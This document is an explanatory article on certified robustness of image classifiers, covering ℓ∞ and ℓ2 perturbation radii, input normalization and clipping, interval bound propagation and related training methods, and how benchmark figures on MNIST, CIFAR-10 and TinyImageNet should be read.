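# Perturbation radii and input normalization in reports of certified robustness

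## What a certified accuracy states

An image classifier uses an image's pixel values to compute a score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Small, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels, often too faint for a person to see, can make the classifier predict a wrong class. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation and the altered image an adversarial example. The goal of work on certified robustness is to prove that, for a given image, no change within a given size limit alters the predicted class.

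Papers on certified robustness mainly report two percentages. Natural accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the classifier gets right. Certified accuracy is the share that it gets right and provably still gets right under every perturbation up to a stated size. Certified accuracy can never exceed natural accuracy, because an image counts toward it only if the classifier gets the unperturbed version right. Most of the difficulty in interpreting a certified accuracy comes from the stated size.

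### Two ways to measure a perturbation

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so 3,072 numbers. A perturbation δ is a list of the same length that somebody adds to the image, and a norm measures how large it is. Two norms matter here:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.
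- The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change: ‖δ‖2 = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²).

The perturbation radius ε defines a ball containing every image within distance ε of the original. The ℓ∞ ball is a box, since every value can change by the full ε at the same time. In the ℓ2 ball, a larger change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the rest. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives examples of changes that fit within an ℓ2 radius of 1.0: one pixel by 255 brightness steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps. With an ℓ∞ radius of 8 steps, every pixel in the image can change by 8 steps, but none can change by more.

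A classifier is robust at an image if it predicts the correct class everywhere in the perturbation ball around that image. The usual way to check this is to show that the margin against every wrong class stays positive over the whole ball. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defines this margin as the logit of the true class minus the logit of the wrong one.

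### A classifier with two inputs

Take an "image" of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and a linear classifier with the score

s(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.8.

The classifier predicts class A when the score is positive and class B otherwise. The image (0.5, 0.5) belongs to class A and scores 1.5 + 2 − 2.8 = 0.7, so the prediction is correct, with a margin of 0.7.

Under an ℓ∞ perturbation of radius ε, the most damaging change lowers both pixels by ε, which reduces the score by (3 + 4)ε = 7ε. At ε = 0.08 the lowest possible score is 0.7 − 0.56 = 0.14, which is positive, so the image is proven robust at this radius. At ε = 0.12 the lowest score is 0.7 − 0.84 = −0.14, so the proof fails. The image is in fact not robust at this radius, because the ball contains the image (0.38, 0.38), which the classifier assigns to class B. The image is robust at every radius below 0.7/7 = 0.1.

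Under the ℓ2 norm, the image passes at radius 0.12. The most damaging perturbation is parallel to the weight vector (3, 4), whose Euclidean length is 5, so the score falls by at most 5ε. At radius 0.12 the lowest score is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. The score reaches zero at radius 0.7/5 = 0.14, which is the standard distance to a linear decision boundary, |w·x + b|/‖w‖2. If this image were the whole test set, the same classifier's certified accuracy at radius 0.12 would be 100% in ℓ2 and 0% in ℓ∞.

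### Proofs from below, attacks from above

This arithmetic gives the exact answer for a linear classifier. Nobody has such a shortcut for a deep network, because finding the smallest margin over the ball is NP-hard, as De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) recall in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*. In practice, researchers use two substitutes: one overestimates this margin and the other underestimates it.

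One way to test robustness is to attack the network. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly changes the image in the direction that raises the classifier's loss, keeping it within the ball of radius ε around the original. If PGD finds a misclassified image, the network is not robust at the original image. If it finds none, one may still exist. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a small network and a handwritten eight for which 200 PGD steps with ten random restarts found no error at ε = 0.1, but exhaustive search of the same ball found an image that the network classifies as a two. The share of images that survive an attack, called the adversarial accuracy, is therefore an upper bound on the share for which the network is robust.

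The other substitute is a verifier. It encloses everything the network could output over the ball in a larger, simpler set, then checks that the true class wins everywhere in that set. If the check succeeds, the network is proven robust over the ball, but a failure may only mean that the set was too large. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) works through a toy network that is robust because the wrong class always scores at least 0.3 below the right one. The simplest enclosure still allows the wrong class to lead by 0.6, so the verifier can't prove robustness and the image counts as a failure.

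Exact verifiers exist too, and given unlimited time they decide every case. They don't get unlimited time. Gowal and colleagues allowed their exact solver ten minutes per image, fell back on a looser method when it ran out, and counted any image still undecided as attackable. So certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robustness, and the full ordering is

certified ≤ truly robust ≤ adversarial ≤ natural.

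The gap between the bounds depends heavily on how the network was trained. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) retrained networks with the main methods under common conditions. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, their network from MTL-IBP, a method that mixes attacks and proofs in its training loss, had a natural accuracy of 78.82%, an adversarial accuracy of 67.69% and a certified accuracy of 64.41%. Its true robust accuracy therefore lies within a range of about three points. A network trained only on PGD attacks had higher natural accuracy (88.67%) and adversarial accuracy (72.41%), but its certified accuracy was roughly zero, based on the first ten images, none of which the verifier could prove robust within 1,000 seconds each. This network could well be the more robust of the two, but nobody can currently prove it.

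The certified accuracy of a fixed network also depends on the verifier. De Palma and colleagues reported 63.24% for their MTL-IBP network at this radius, using branch and bound, a procedure that splits a hard verification problem into easier cases. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) lists 51.35% for the same configuration under verification that uses less compute, almost twelve points lower with no change in robustness.

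### Pixel values, normalization and clipping

Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Most papers on robustness divide these values by 255, which gives a scale from 0 to 1, called pixel space, where one brightness step is 1/255, or about 0.004. The scale is fairly clear when a radius is written as 2/255, but not when it is written as 0.1. Gowal and colleagues add a footnote to say that their ε refers to images with values between 0 and 1.

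Many training pipelines then subtract the dataset mean from each value and divide by a standard deviation, usually separately for each colour channel, which puts the inputs in normalized space. The subtraction doesn't change the size of a perturbation, but the division does, so a radius of 2/255 in normalized space describes a different ball from 2/255 in pixel space (a later section gives the conversion). Müller and colleagues avoid this problem by perturbing the image before normalizing it, which keeps ε in pixel space. In their footnote, Gowal and colleagues describe their images as "normalized between 0 and 1", but in the terms used here those images are in pixel space.

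No real image has a pixel value below 0 or above 1, but a perturbation ball around a black pixel extends below 0. Clipping the ball to the valid range removes these values. Müller and colleagues define their ball to include only valid inputs, while Gowal and colleagues and De Palma and colleagues define theirs without this restriction. Readers can't always tell from a paper's formula whether its code clipped the ball.

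Clipping can determine whether an image is certified. In the two-pixel classifier, the image (0, 0.875) also has a score of 0.7. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.12, the unclipped ball contains the point (−0.12, 0.755), which has a score of −0.14, so certification fails. With clipping, the first pixel cannot go below 0. The worst image is then (0, 0.755), and its score of 0.22 is still positive, so certification succeeds. A proof for the unclipped ball also covers the clipped ball, but not vice versa, so of two otherwise identical results, the one without clipping is stronger.

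### The methods behind the numbers

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest verifier and also the basis of a training method. It starts from the input box and computes a lower and an upper bound for every unit, layer by layer. At a linear layer, it multiplies the half-width of the box by the absolute values of the weights, just as 3 + 4 multiplied ε above. Mao and colleagues illustrate it with y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The sum lies in [−2, 2] and the ReLU in [0, 2], so y cannot be negative. The bounds are loose for an ordinary network, but Gowal and colleagues found that a network trained against them adapts until they become tight.

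Three relatives of IBP recur in the results:

- CROWN-IBP keeps the IBP bounds for the inner layers and computes tighter, linear bounds for the final output.
- SABR, the method of Müller and colleagues, first runs an attack to find a bad point in the ball and then applies IBP to a small box around that point. Its training loss no longer covers the whole ball, so the proof has to come from a separate verifier after training.
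- MTL-IBP, from De Palma and colleagues, trains on a weighted sum of the attack loss and the IBP loss. A weight of 0 on the IBP part gives plain adversarial training, and a weight of 1 gives plain IBP.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) puts IBP at the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training. That seems right for ordinary ReLU networks under ℓ∞ perturbations, but it is too broad as a statement about certified accuracy in general. In the comparison by De Palma and colleagues, a specialized architecture called SortNet reaches 40.39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, against 35.44% for MTL-IBP. The retuned IBP-family networks that Kaulen and colleagues tabulate in 2026 still reach only about 35%.

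SortNet is a Lipschitz-constrained network. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. If a margin can change by at most L per unit of input distance, a margin of m certifies a radius of m/L without any search. The linear classifier above has L = 7 in ℓ∞ and L = 5 in ℓ2. Cohen and colleagues judged such global bounds very loose for expressive networks. Many later methods build the constraint into the layers, for ℓ2 or ℓ∞.

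Randomized smoothing turns any base network into a new classifier, which adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and returns the class that the base network predicts most often. Cohen and colleagues guarantee an ℓ2 radius that grows with the margin of this vote and the strength of the noise. They estimate the vote from a sample (100,000 noisy copies per image in their main experiments), so each image has at most a 0.1% chance of receiving a wrong radius.

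### Reading "64% certified"

The 64.41% from *CTBENCH* is a typical headline figure. A reader who sees it shortened to "64% certified" needs the following information to interpret it.

- Which dataset, and in what form? Here it is CIFAR-10. On TinyImageNet, a harder set with more classes, Mao and colleagues certify 27.73% with the same method at half the radius. Even the name may not be enough: Müller and colleagues crop TinyImageNet images to 56 × 56 pixels, and not everyone does.
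- Which norm? This figure is for ℓ∞ and cannot go next to one for ℓ2.
- What test radius? It is 2/255. At 8/255 the certified accuracy of MTL-IBP in the same benchmark drops to 35.41%.
- On what scale is the radius? A 2/255 in pixel space and a 2/255 in normalized space are different tests.
- Does the ball include impossible pixel values, or did the evaluation clip them?
- Which model did the authors test? "MTL-IBP" covers many networks, since its settings trade natural accuracy against certified accuracy, and the training radius need not match the test radius. Kaulen and colleagues also point out that researchers commonly choose those settings on the test set itself. When they chose them on separate validation images, every method they tried came out worse at 2/255. For randomized smoothing the guarantee belongs to the voting classifier, and the base network on its own has none.

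## Choosing the test radius for ℓ∞ perturbations

A certificate can use any ℓ∞ radius, but most papers report some of the same five: 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST (small greyscale images of handwritten digits), 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 1/255 on TinyImageNet. Early papers used these values, and later authors mostly kept them so that new results could be compared with old ones. A newer training method can beat an older one by eight points at one of these radii, with no measurable difference at another.

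### Where the five radii come from

The radius of 0.1 on MNIST comes from some of the first networks trained to be provably robust. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) used it in *Certified defenses against adversarial examples*, and Wong and Kolter (2017) used it in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*. Wong and Kolter proved that no perturbation of this size could raise their network's test error above 5.8%. Papers of that period usually reported this robust error, which is 100% minus the certified accuracy, so 5.8% corresponds to a certified accuracy of 94.2%. Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) reduced the error to 3.1% in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*.

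The radii of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 come from work on attacks. Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards deep learning models resistant to adversarial attacks*, trained networks to withstand PGD at these radii but did not prove that the networks were robust. Researchers who wanted proofs adopted the same radii, initially with poor results. Wong and colleagues call 8/255 "the amount typically considered in empirical works". Their best single network had a certified accuracy of 21.8% at that radius, while the network of Madry and colleagues classified 47% of images correctly under the best attacks then known. On MNIST at 0.3, the best single network of Wong and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 56.9%.

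CIFAR-10 is also tested at a smaller radius, 2/255, which comes from the literature on certified robustness. The best earlier result that Wong and colleagues cite at this radius, from Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), is a robust error of 80%, or 20% certified accuracy. That method only verified existing networks. Wong and colleagues instead trained a single network to be easier to verify, and reached 53.9% certified accuracy.

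Their headline figure at 2/255 is higher, 63.6%, which would still be within two points of the best result of 2026. It comes from a cascade, a series of networks in which each handles only the images that the earlier ones could not certify. The cascade's natural accuracy was 64.1%, about 15 points below that of the 2026 network. Its certificate also seems unsound, because a perturbed copy of a certified image can fail the first network's check and be passed to the next network, which may give a different answer.

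Papers began reporting results on TinyImageNet later. The earliest result that Mao and colleagues list for it at a radius of 1/255 is a certified accuracy of 17.93%, from Xu and colleagues (2020).

### What the radii allow

A radius of 1/255, 2/255 or 8/255 allows every colour value in the image to change at once by up to one, two or eight brightness steps. The MNIST radii of 0.1 and 0.3 are much larger, at 25.5 and 76.5 steps. Ordinary image files hold only whole steps, so for stored images these radii allow changes of at most 25 and 76 steps.

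Networks reach about 94% certified accuracy on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, but about 65% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, even though the MNIST radius is 38 times as large. This is in large part because most MNIST pixels are close to pure black or pure white. At a radius of 0.3, a black pixel can rise only to 0.3 and a white one can fall only to 0.7, so a classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white at a threshold of 0.5 removes the perturbation completely from any pixel that starts below 0.2 or above 0.8. Photographs have many intermediate values, and rounding them would destroy the picture.

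The test radius also has a hard upper limit. At a radius of 0.5, the grey image with every pixel at 0.5 lies in the ball around every image. A classifier assigns that grey image to one class, so it can be robust only at images of that class. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, certified accuracy at 0.5 therefore cannot exceed 10%. More generally, if two images of different classes are within 2ε of each other, their balls of radius ε share the midpoint, and no classifier can be robust at both.

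### Old and new methods at each radius

In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues train every method in one codebase on the same seven-layer convolutional network and tune each method's settings separately. They verify the networks with the same branch-and-bound verifier, MN-BaB, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. The table gives their certified accuracies for plain IBP (2018) and MTL-IBP (2023).

| Benchmark | Brightness steps | IBP | MTL-IBP | Difference (points) |
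|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 25.5 | 98.26% | 98.37% | 0.11 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 76.5 | 93.80% | 93.90% | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2 | 55.99% | 64.41% | 8.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 8 | 35.28% | 35.41% | 0.13 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 1 | 19.82% | 27.73% | 7.91 |

Each of these test sets has 10,000 images, so MTL-IBP certifies 842 more images than IBP at 2/255 and 13 more at 8/255. Changing the random seed can shift the count by more than 13 images. When Mao and colleagues trained with three seeds, mean certified accuracy at 8/255 was 34.99% for IBP (standard deviation 0.28) and 35.23% for MTL-IBP (standard deviation 0.18). On MNIST at 0.3, both means were 93.82%.

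Rankings at 8/255 are no more stable. STAPS, another method in the benchmark, shrinks the input box as SABR does, applies IBP to the first part of the network and uses an attack for the rest. At 8/255 it ranks fifth of the six certified training methods in the main results, but first when results are averaged over three seeds. At 2/255 the order of all six is the same in both sets of results.

At 8/255, MTL-IBP's advantage is in natural accuracy, where it reaches 54.28% against 48.51% for IBP. Part of its earlier lead in certified accuracy came from weak baselines. On MNIST at 0.3, the published results were 93.10% for IBP and 93.62% for the best newer methods, but IBP reaches 93.80% after retuning.

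The same split appears in newer work. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) introduces CC-Dist, which trains a network to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained teacher. The paper compares it with CC-IBP, a close relative of MTL-IBP that is the same method without the teacher, over six training runs each. At 2/255, mean certified accuracy is 64.43% for CC-Dist and 63.51% for CC-IBP, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. At 8/255, the means are 35.05% and 34.89%, with intervals of roughly half a point on either side. Only the 2/255 results are evidence that the teacher improves certified accuracy, so a reader shown a single radius would reach a conclusion that depends on which one was reported.

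### Why the lead shrinks at large radii

A small example shows how the radius affects IBP. The network has two hidden units, h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, and its margin is h₁ + h₂. It has no ReLUs, to keep the arithmetic simple. The x₂ terms cancel, so the margin is 2x₁, and a perturbation of radius ε lowers it by at most 2ε. IBP does not account for the cancellation. It gives each hidden unit a half-width of 2ε and adds the two, so its lower bound falls by 4ε.

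Suppose the margin on an unperturbed input is 0.1. At radius 2/255, the true worst-case margin is 0.084 and the IBP lower bound is 0.069, both positive. At 8/255, the true worst-case margin is 0.037, but the IBP bound is −0.025. The network is robust on this input at both radii, but IBP can prove it only at 2/255.

In this example the slack grows in proportion to the radius. Mao and colleagues note that in deep networks it also grows exponentially with depth. Training against IBP bounds removes most of the slack by constraining the weights, but it lowers natural accuracy. On CIFAR-10, their network's natural accuracy is 91.27% with standard training, 67.49% with IBP at 2/255 and 48.51% with IBP at 8/255. With PGD adversarial training, which doesn't use bounds, it is 88.67% at 2/255 and 78.71% at 8/255.

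At 2/255 the newer methods avoid much of this drawback. In the best settings that Mao and colleagues found, MTL-IBP gives the IBP loss a weight of 0.01, and SABR propagates a box with 0.1 of the full radius. At 8/255 the weight rises to 0.5 and the box to 0.7 of the full radius. The newer methods are therefore closer to IBP at the larger radius, so it is not surprising that they certify about as many images as IBP does.

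The same paper also measured propagation tightness, the ratio between the width of the best possible output bounds and the width of the IBP bounds, computed on a local linear approximation of the network. A ratio near 1 means that IBP is almost exact. At the small radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks with lower tightness consistently had higher certified accuracy. This relation does not hold at the large radii, where the network with the highest certified accuracy does not necessarily have the loosest bounds.

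#### What the verifier adds

Certifying a network with loose bounds requires a strong verifier. At 2/255, IBP alone certifies 0.62% of images for the MTL-IBP network of Mao and colleagues, CROWN-IBP certifies 23.31%, and MN-BaB reaches the reported 64.41%. For their IBP-trained network, the same verifiers certify 54.22%, 54.57% and 55.99%, respectively. With IBP as the only verifier, the older training method would have scored more than 53 points higher.

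A compute-intensive verifier improves certified accuracy much less at 8/255 than at 2/255. For the original MTL-IBP configuration, branch and bound added almost twelve points at 2/255 but raised certified accuracy only from 34.64% to 35.44% at 8/255, according to figures collected by Kaulen and colleagues. This removes another advantage of the newer methods, which rely on the verifier to prove robustness where their training loss leaves the bounds loose.

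#### MNIST has little room left

The near-tie on MNIST has a different cause. Standard training reaches a natural accuracy of 99.50%, and the best certified accuracy in the benchmark at 0.1 is 98.52%. At 0.3, the best certified accuracy is 93.95%, and the network that best resists attacks has an adversarial accuracy of 95.02%. This last figure is only an upper bound on that one network's robust accuracy, but it suggests that little is left to gain.

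The methods also mostly fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues counted how many of their six certified networks succeed on each test image. On MNIST at 0.3, all six certify 9,180 images and none certifies 452, so the choice of method matters for only 368. Kaulen and colleagues suspect a performance barrier in this setting.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the six networks disagree on 2,526 images, so they certify quite different sets but reach similar totals. Higher totals also look possible, because the best adversarially trained network in the benchmark has an adversarial accuracy of 42.48% at this radius. The similarity therefore seems to come more from IBP-based training than from the data.

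### Methods that suit one radius

CROWN-IBP trains with tighter bounds than IBP because it uses linear relaxations for the final bounds. In the benchmark of Mao and colleagues, its certified accuracy is higher than IBP's at 2/255 (57.11% against 55.99%) but lower at 8/255 (32.59% against 35.28%).

This pattern is several years old. In *Fast certified robust training with short warmup*, Shi and colleagues (2021) improved the initialization and regularization of IBP. Their IBP network certified 34.97% at 8/255, ahead of the 33.38% published for CROWN-IBP, but 52.85% at 2/255, behind CROWN-IBP's 53.97%. The linear relaxation of Wong and colleagues (2018) shows the pattern even more clearly. It certified 53.9% at 2/255, close to both of the other methods, but 21.8% at 8/255, far below either.

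When tighter relaxations fail, the usual explanation is that they make the training loss discontinuous and sensitive to small weight changes, which outweighs the benefit of better bounds. It is less clear why this does less damage at 2/255, but one plausible reason is that fewer ReLUs can switch between on and off within a small ball. A ReLU that stays on or off throughout the ball is linear there and needs no relaxation.

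The opposite case, a method that does well at 8/255, is the ℓ∞-distance network. An ordinary unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. A unit in an ℓ∞-distance network instead computes

u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b,

the distance between its input x and a learned vector w, plus a constant. By the triangle inequality, moving x by at most ε in ℓ∞ changes u by at most ε. Every unit in a layer obeys this limit, so the layer's whole output also moves by at most ε in ℓ∞, and the argument repeats for the next layer. Each logit therefore changes by at most ε and each margin by at most 2ε, however deep the network is. An image is certified if its smallest margin exceeds 2ε, which is 0.063 at 8/255. Checking this takes one ordinary pass through the network.

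Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, raised the certified accuracy of these networks at 8/255 from 33.30% to 40.06% with a new training loss. SortNet, a later 1-Lipschitz design, still leads at this radius. At 2/255, however, it certifies 56.94%, about eight points below the best ReLU network. On TinyImageNet it certifies 18.18%, more than twelve points below the best ReLU network. SortNet would therefore rank above every ReLU network in a report that tested only at 8/255, but near the bottom in one that tested only at 2/255.

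### The best results of 2025 and 2026

The most recent method with results at all five radii is AD-CERT, from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. Like CC-Dist, it uses an adversarially trained teacher. The network is trained on attacked images to match the class probabilities that the teacher gives for the clean ones, while a separate IBP loss keeps the network verifiable. The table lists the highest certified accuracies among the comparisons discussed here.

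| Benchmark | Method | Natural | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | AD-CERT | 99.25% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP, retuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 98.52% | 94.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, any architecture | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, ReLU networks | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 39.75% | 30.67% |

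The two retuned results come from settings chosen on the test set, so they are probably somewhat too high. The SortNet figure may be lower than the best result for 1-Lipschitz networks, since *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* mentions that these networks improve further with additional generated training data.

Some of these leads are tiny. On MNIST at 0.1, AD-CERT beats the best earlier result in its comparison by 0.01 points, which is one image. At 0.3, it beats the best earlier result by three images, but the retuned IBP network beats AD-CERT by two. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its lead over the next ReLU network is 0.32 points, or 32 images, which is within the range that different seeds produce. Its 0.48-point lead at 2/255 is a little more persuasive, though still small.

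Over a longer period, certified accuracy for ReLU networks has improved much more at 2/255 than at 8/255. At 8/255, it rose from 34.97% in 2021 to 35.84% in 2026. At 2/255, it rose from about 54% to 65% over roughly the same years.

### Keeping the standard radii or adding others

A short list of radii saves computation, because each new radius normally requires more training, tuning and verification. Certifying the single MTL-IBP network at 2/255 took Mao and colleagues about 75 hours. A fixed list also makes it harder for authors to pick the radius that makes their method look best. That choice can matter, since MTL-IBP's lead over IBP in the results above ranges from 0.1 to 8.4 points.

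The case against the list is that there is no particular reason to use these radii. Wong and colleagues ended their paper by calling the question of which perturbations a network should withstand one of the field's major challenges, and the radii in use have hardly changed since. On CIFAR-10, the newer methods lose their lead somewhere between 2/255 and 8/255, but the standard tables don't show where. Years of tuning at the same few radii may also have produced methods that work better at those radii than at the ones in between.

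Evaluating each trained network at several radii takes less computation. True robust accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows, because the larger ball contains the smaller one, and any proof at 8/255 is also a proof at 2/255. Mao and colleagues tabulate results from Lyu and colleagues (2024) for a form of randomized smoothing adapted to ℓ∞. With a noise level of 0.5, the classifier certifies 51.98% at 2/255 and 8.96% at 8/255. With a noise level of 1.5, it certifies 31.41% and 14.57%. The ranking reverses between the two radii, so neither radius alone shows which classifier is better.

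Another option is to use a smaller radius. *SoK: Certified Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Xie and Li, 2023) reportedly includes radii of 0.02 on MNIST and 0.5/255 on CIFAR-10. The MNIST radius is 5.1 steps of 8-bit brightness. The CIFAR-10 radius is half a step, which can still separate a good verifier from a poor one on networks that are hard to verify. But it has almost no value as a security claim, because an attacker can't save any change that small in an ordinary 8-bit image file.

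On balance, the standard radii seem worth keeping, but a new method for CIFAR-10 needs results at both 2/255 and 8/255. At 8/255, a gain of less than one percentage point is not meaningful without results from several seeds. Authors can add a third radius if their application suggests one. MNIST results at either of its standard radii are now mainly a check that the code works.

### What rounding does

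Papers and configuration files sometimes give the radius as a decimal, and sometimes divide by 256 instead of 255. One step in pixel space is 1/255, because an 8-bit value has 256 possible levels with 255 steps between them. Dividing by 256 comes from counting the levels instead of the steps.

| Intended radius | Written as | Actual size in steps | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.03 | 7.65 | 4.4% too small |
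| 8/255 | 0.031 | 7.91 | 1.2% too small |
| 8/255 | 8/256 | 7.97 | 0.4% too small |
| 2/255 | 0.008 | 2.04 | 2.0% too large |
| 2/255 | 0.01 | 2.55 | 27.5% too large |
| 1/255 | 0.004 | 1.02 | 2.0% too large |

The results above give a rough estimate of how much this changes certified accuracy. Between 2/255 and 8/255, the figures for MTL-IBP fall by 29 points, or 4.8 points per step of 1/255, but they come from two separately trained networks. The smoothed classifier with noise level 1.5, which is a single model, loses 2.8 points per step over the same range. The true slope near 8/255 may differ from both averages.

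Rounding 8/255 to 0.03 shortens the radius by 0.35 steps, which at these slopes adds between 1.0 and 1.7 points. That is at least three times AD-CERT's lead over the next ReLU network at this radius. Using 8/256 instead of 8/255 adds about 0.1 points, which is too small to matter in most comparisons but is about the size of the gap between IBP and MTL-IBP.

Rounding down to 7.97 steps also means the certificate no longer covers stored images in which some value has changed by exactly eight steps. The certified accuracy barely changes, because the verifier works with continuous values. Rounding up is safer, since a proof at the larger radius also covers the intended one, but it makes the method look slightly worse than it is. Writing the radius as a fraction of 255 in both the code and the paper avoids both problems.

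## Choosing the test radius for ℓ2 perturbations

The usual ℓ2 radius on CIFAR-10 is 36/255, or about 0.141. It comes from an attempt to roughly match the size of the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255. The calculation seems to have left out the colour channels, and it measured size by volume, which is a poor guide to how hard a ball is to certify. The radius remained in use anyway, and later papers also used it on images with 49 times as many pixels.

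### Where 1.58 and 36/255 come from

Wong and colleagues ran their main experiments in ℓ∞ and put a set of ℓ2 results in an appendix. For these they wanted an ℓ2 ball with roughly the same volume as the ℓ∞ ball they had already used. Their conversion is

ε2 = √(d/π) · ε∞,

where d is the number of input values. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 values, so the factor is √(784/π) = 15.8, and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 becomes an ℓ2 radius of 1.58.

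For CIFAR-10, Wong and colleagues report only that 2/255 becomes 36/255, so the following arithmetic is a reconstruction. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which gives a factor of √(3072/π) = 31.3 and a radius of 62.5/255. A radius of 36/255 requires a factor of 18, which is close to √(1024/π) = 18.05, where 1,024 is the pixel count (32 × 32) without the three colour channels. Their paper does not explain this choice. If it was a mistake, MNIST would not have exposed it, because a greyscale image has one value per pixel.

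The formula is itself approximate, and the appendix describes it as "an overapproximation within a constant factor". The ℓ∞ ball has volume (2ε∞)^d and the ℓ2 ball has volume π^(d/2) · ε2^d / Γ(d/2 + 1), where Γ is the function that extends the factorial to fractions. Setting the two equal gives

ε2 = (2/√π) · Γ(d/2 + 1)^(1/d) · ε∞,

which for large d is about 14% below the simple formula.

| Input values counted | ℓ∞ radius | ℓ2 radius, simple formula | ℓ2 radius, exactly equal volume |
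|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 784 | 0.1 | 1.58 | 1.36 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,024 (pixels only) | 2/255 | 36.1/255 | 31.1/255 |
| CIFAR-10, 3,072 (all colour values) | 2/255 | 62.5/255 | 53.7/255 |

A 14% error in the radius causes a much larger error in volume, because volume grows with the d-th power of the radius. On MNIST, the ℓ2 ball of radius 1.58 has more than 10^50 times the volume of the ℓ∞ ball it was supposed to match. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ2 ball of radius 36/255 is too small, with a volume about 10^534 times smaller than that of its ℓ∞ counterpart.

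If the radius had been calculated with all three colour channels, the reported scores would also be eight or nine points lower. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) reports that the network CHORD LiResNet certifies 78.1% of CIFAR-10 test images at 36/255. The same network certifies 69.5% at a radius of 0.25, or 63.75/255, which is close to what the formula gives for all 3,072 values.

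Wong and colleagues found that any two digits in MNIST are at least 3.24 apart in ℓ2 distance. The radius of 1.58 is just under half of that, so no two balls overlap. This rules out the shared midpoints described in the previous section, but a radius of 1.58 may still be hard to certify.

### Why equal volume does not mean equal difficulty

The two balls have very different shapes. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255 extends 2 brightness steps along any single colour value, but its corners are 2 × √3072 ≈ 111 steps from the centre. The ℓ2 ball of radius 36/255 extends 36 steps in every direction. It contains a change of 36 steps to one value, which the ℓ∞ ball excludes, as well as changes of 2 steps to 324 values or 1 step to 1,296 values. It does not contain a change of 2 steps to all 3,072 values, which the ℓ∞ ball allows.

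Which ball is more dangerous depends on the classifier. For a linear classifier, as in the two-pixel example, the largest change an ℓ∞ perturbation can make to the output is the radius times the sum of the absolute weights. For an ℓ2 perturbation, it is the radius times the Euclidean length of the weight vector. Neither formula uses the ball's volume. If all 3,072 weights are the same size, the sum is 55.4 times the length, and the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255 allows a change three times as large as the ℓ2 ball of radius 36/255 does. If only one weight is nonzero, the sum and the length are equal, and the ℓ2 ball allows a change 18 times as large as the ℓ∞ ball does.

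Volume predicts certified accuracy poorly in the results of Wong and colleagues. On MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, the single networks in their tests of width and depth had certified accuracies between 93.5% and 95.8%. At the supposedly matching ℓ2 radius of 1.58, their best single network reached 44.5%. On CIFAR-10, the scores were 53.9% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 and 52.0% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. The two radii were therefore about equally difficult on CIFAR-10, even though their volumes are much further apart there than on MNIST. If the formula had used all 3,072 values, the ℓ2 score on CIFAR-10 would presumably have been well below the ℓ∞ score.

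De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) provide a more controlled test in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*. They trained CIFAR-10 networks against perturbations along a limited number of random, mutually orthogonal directions, with the maximum length fixed at 2.5. Such a set consists of line segments, so its volume is zero however many directions it includes. As they added directions, certified training fell further behind adversarial training, by up to 15 points in error on unperturbed images and up to 5 points in robust error. They attribute this to a greater chance that some perturbation points towards the decision boundary. Volume cannot account for the result, although the experiment measures the gap between two training methods rather than difficulty itself.

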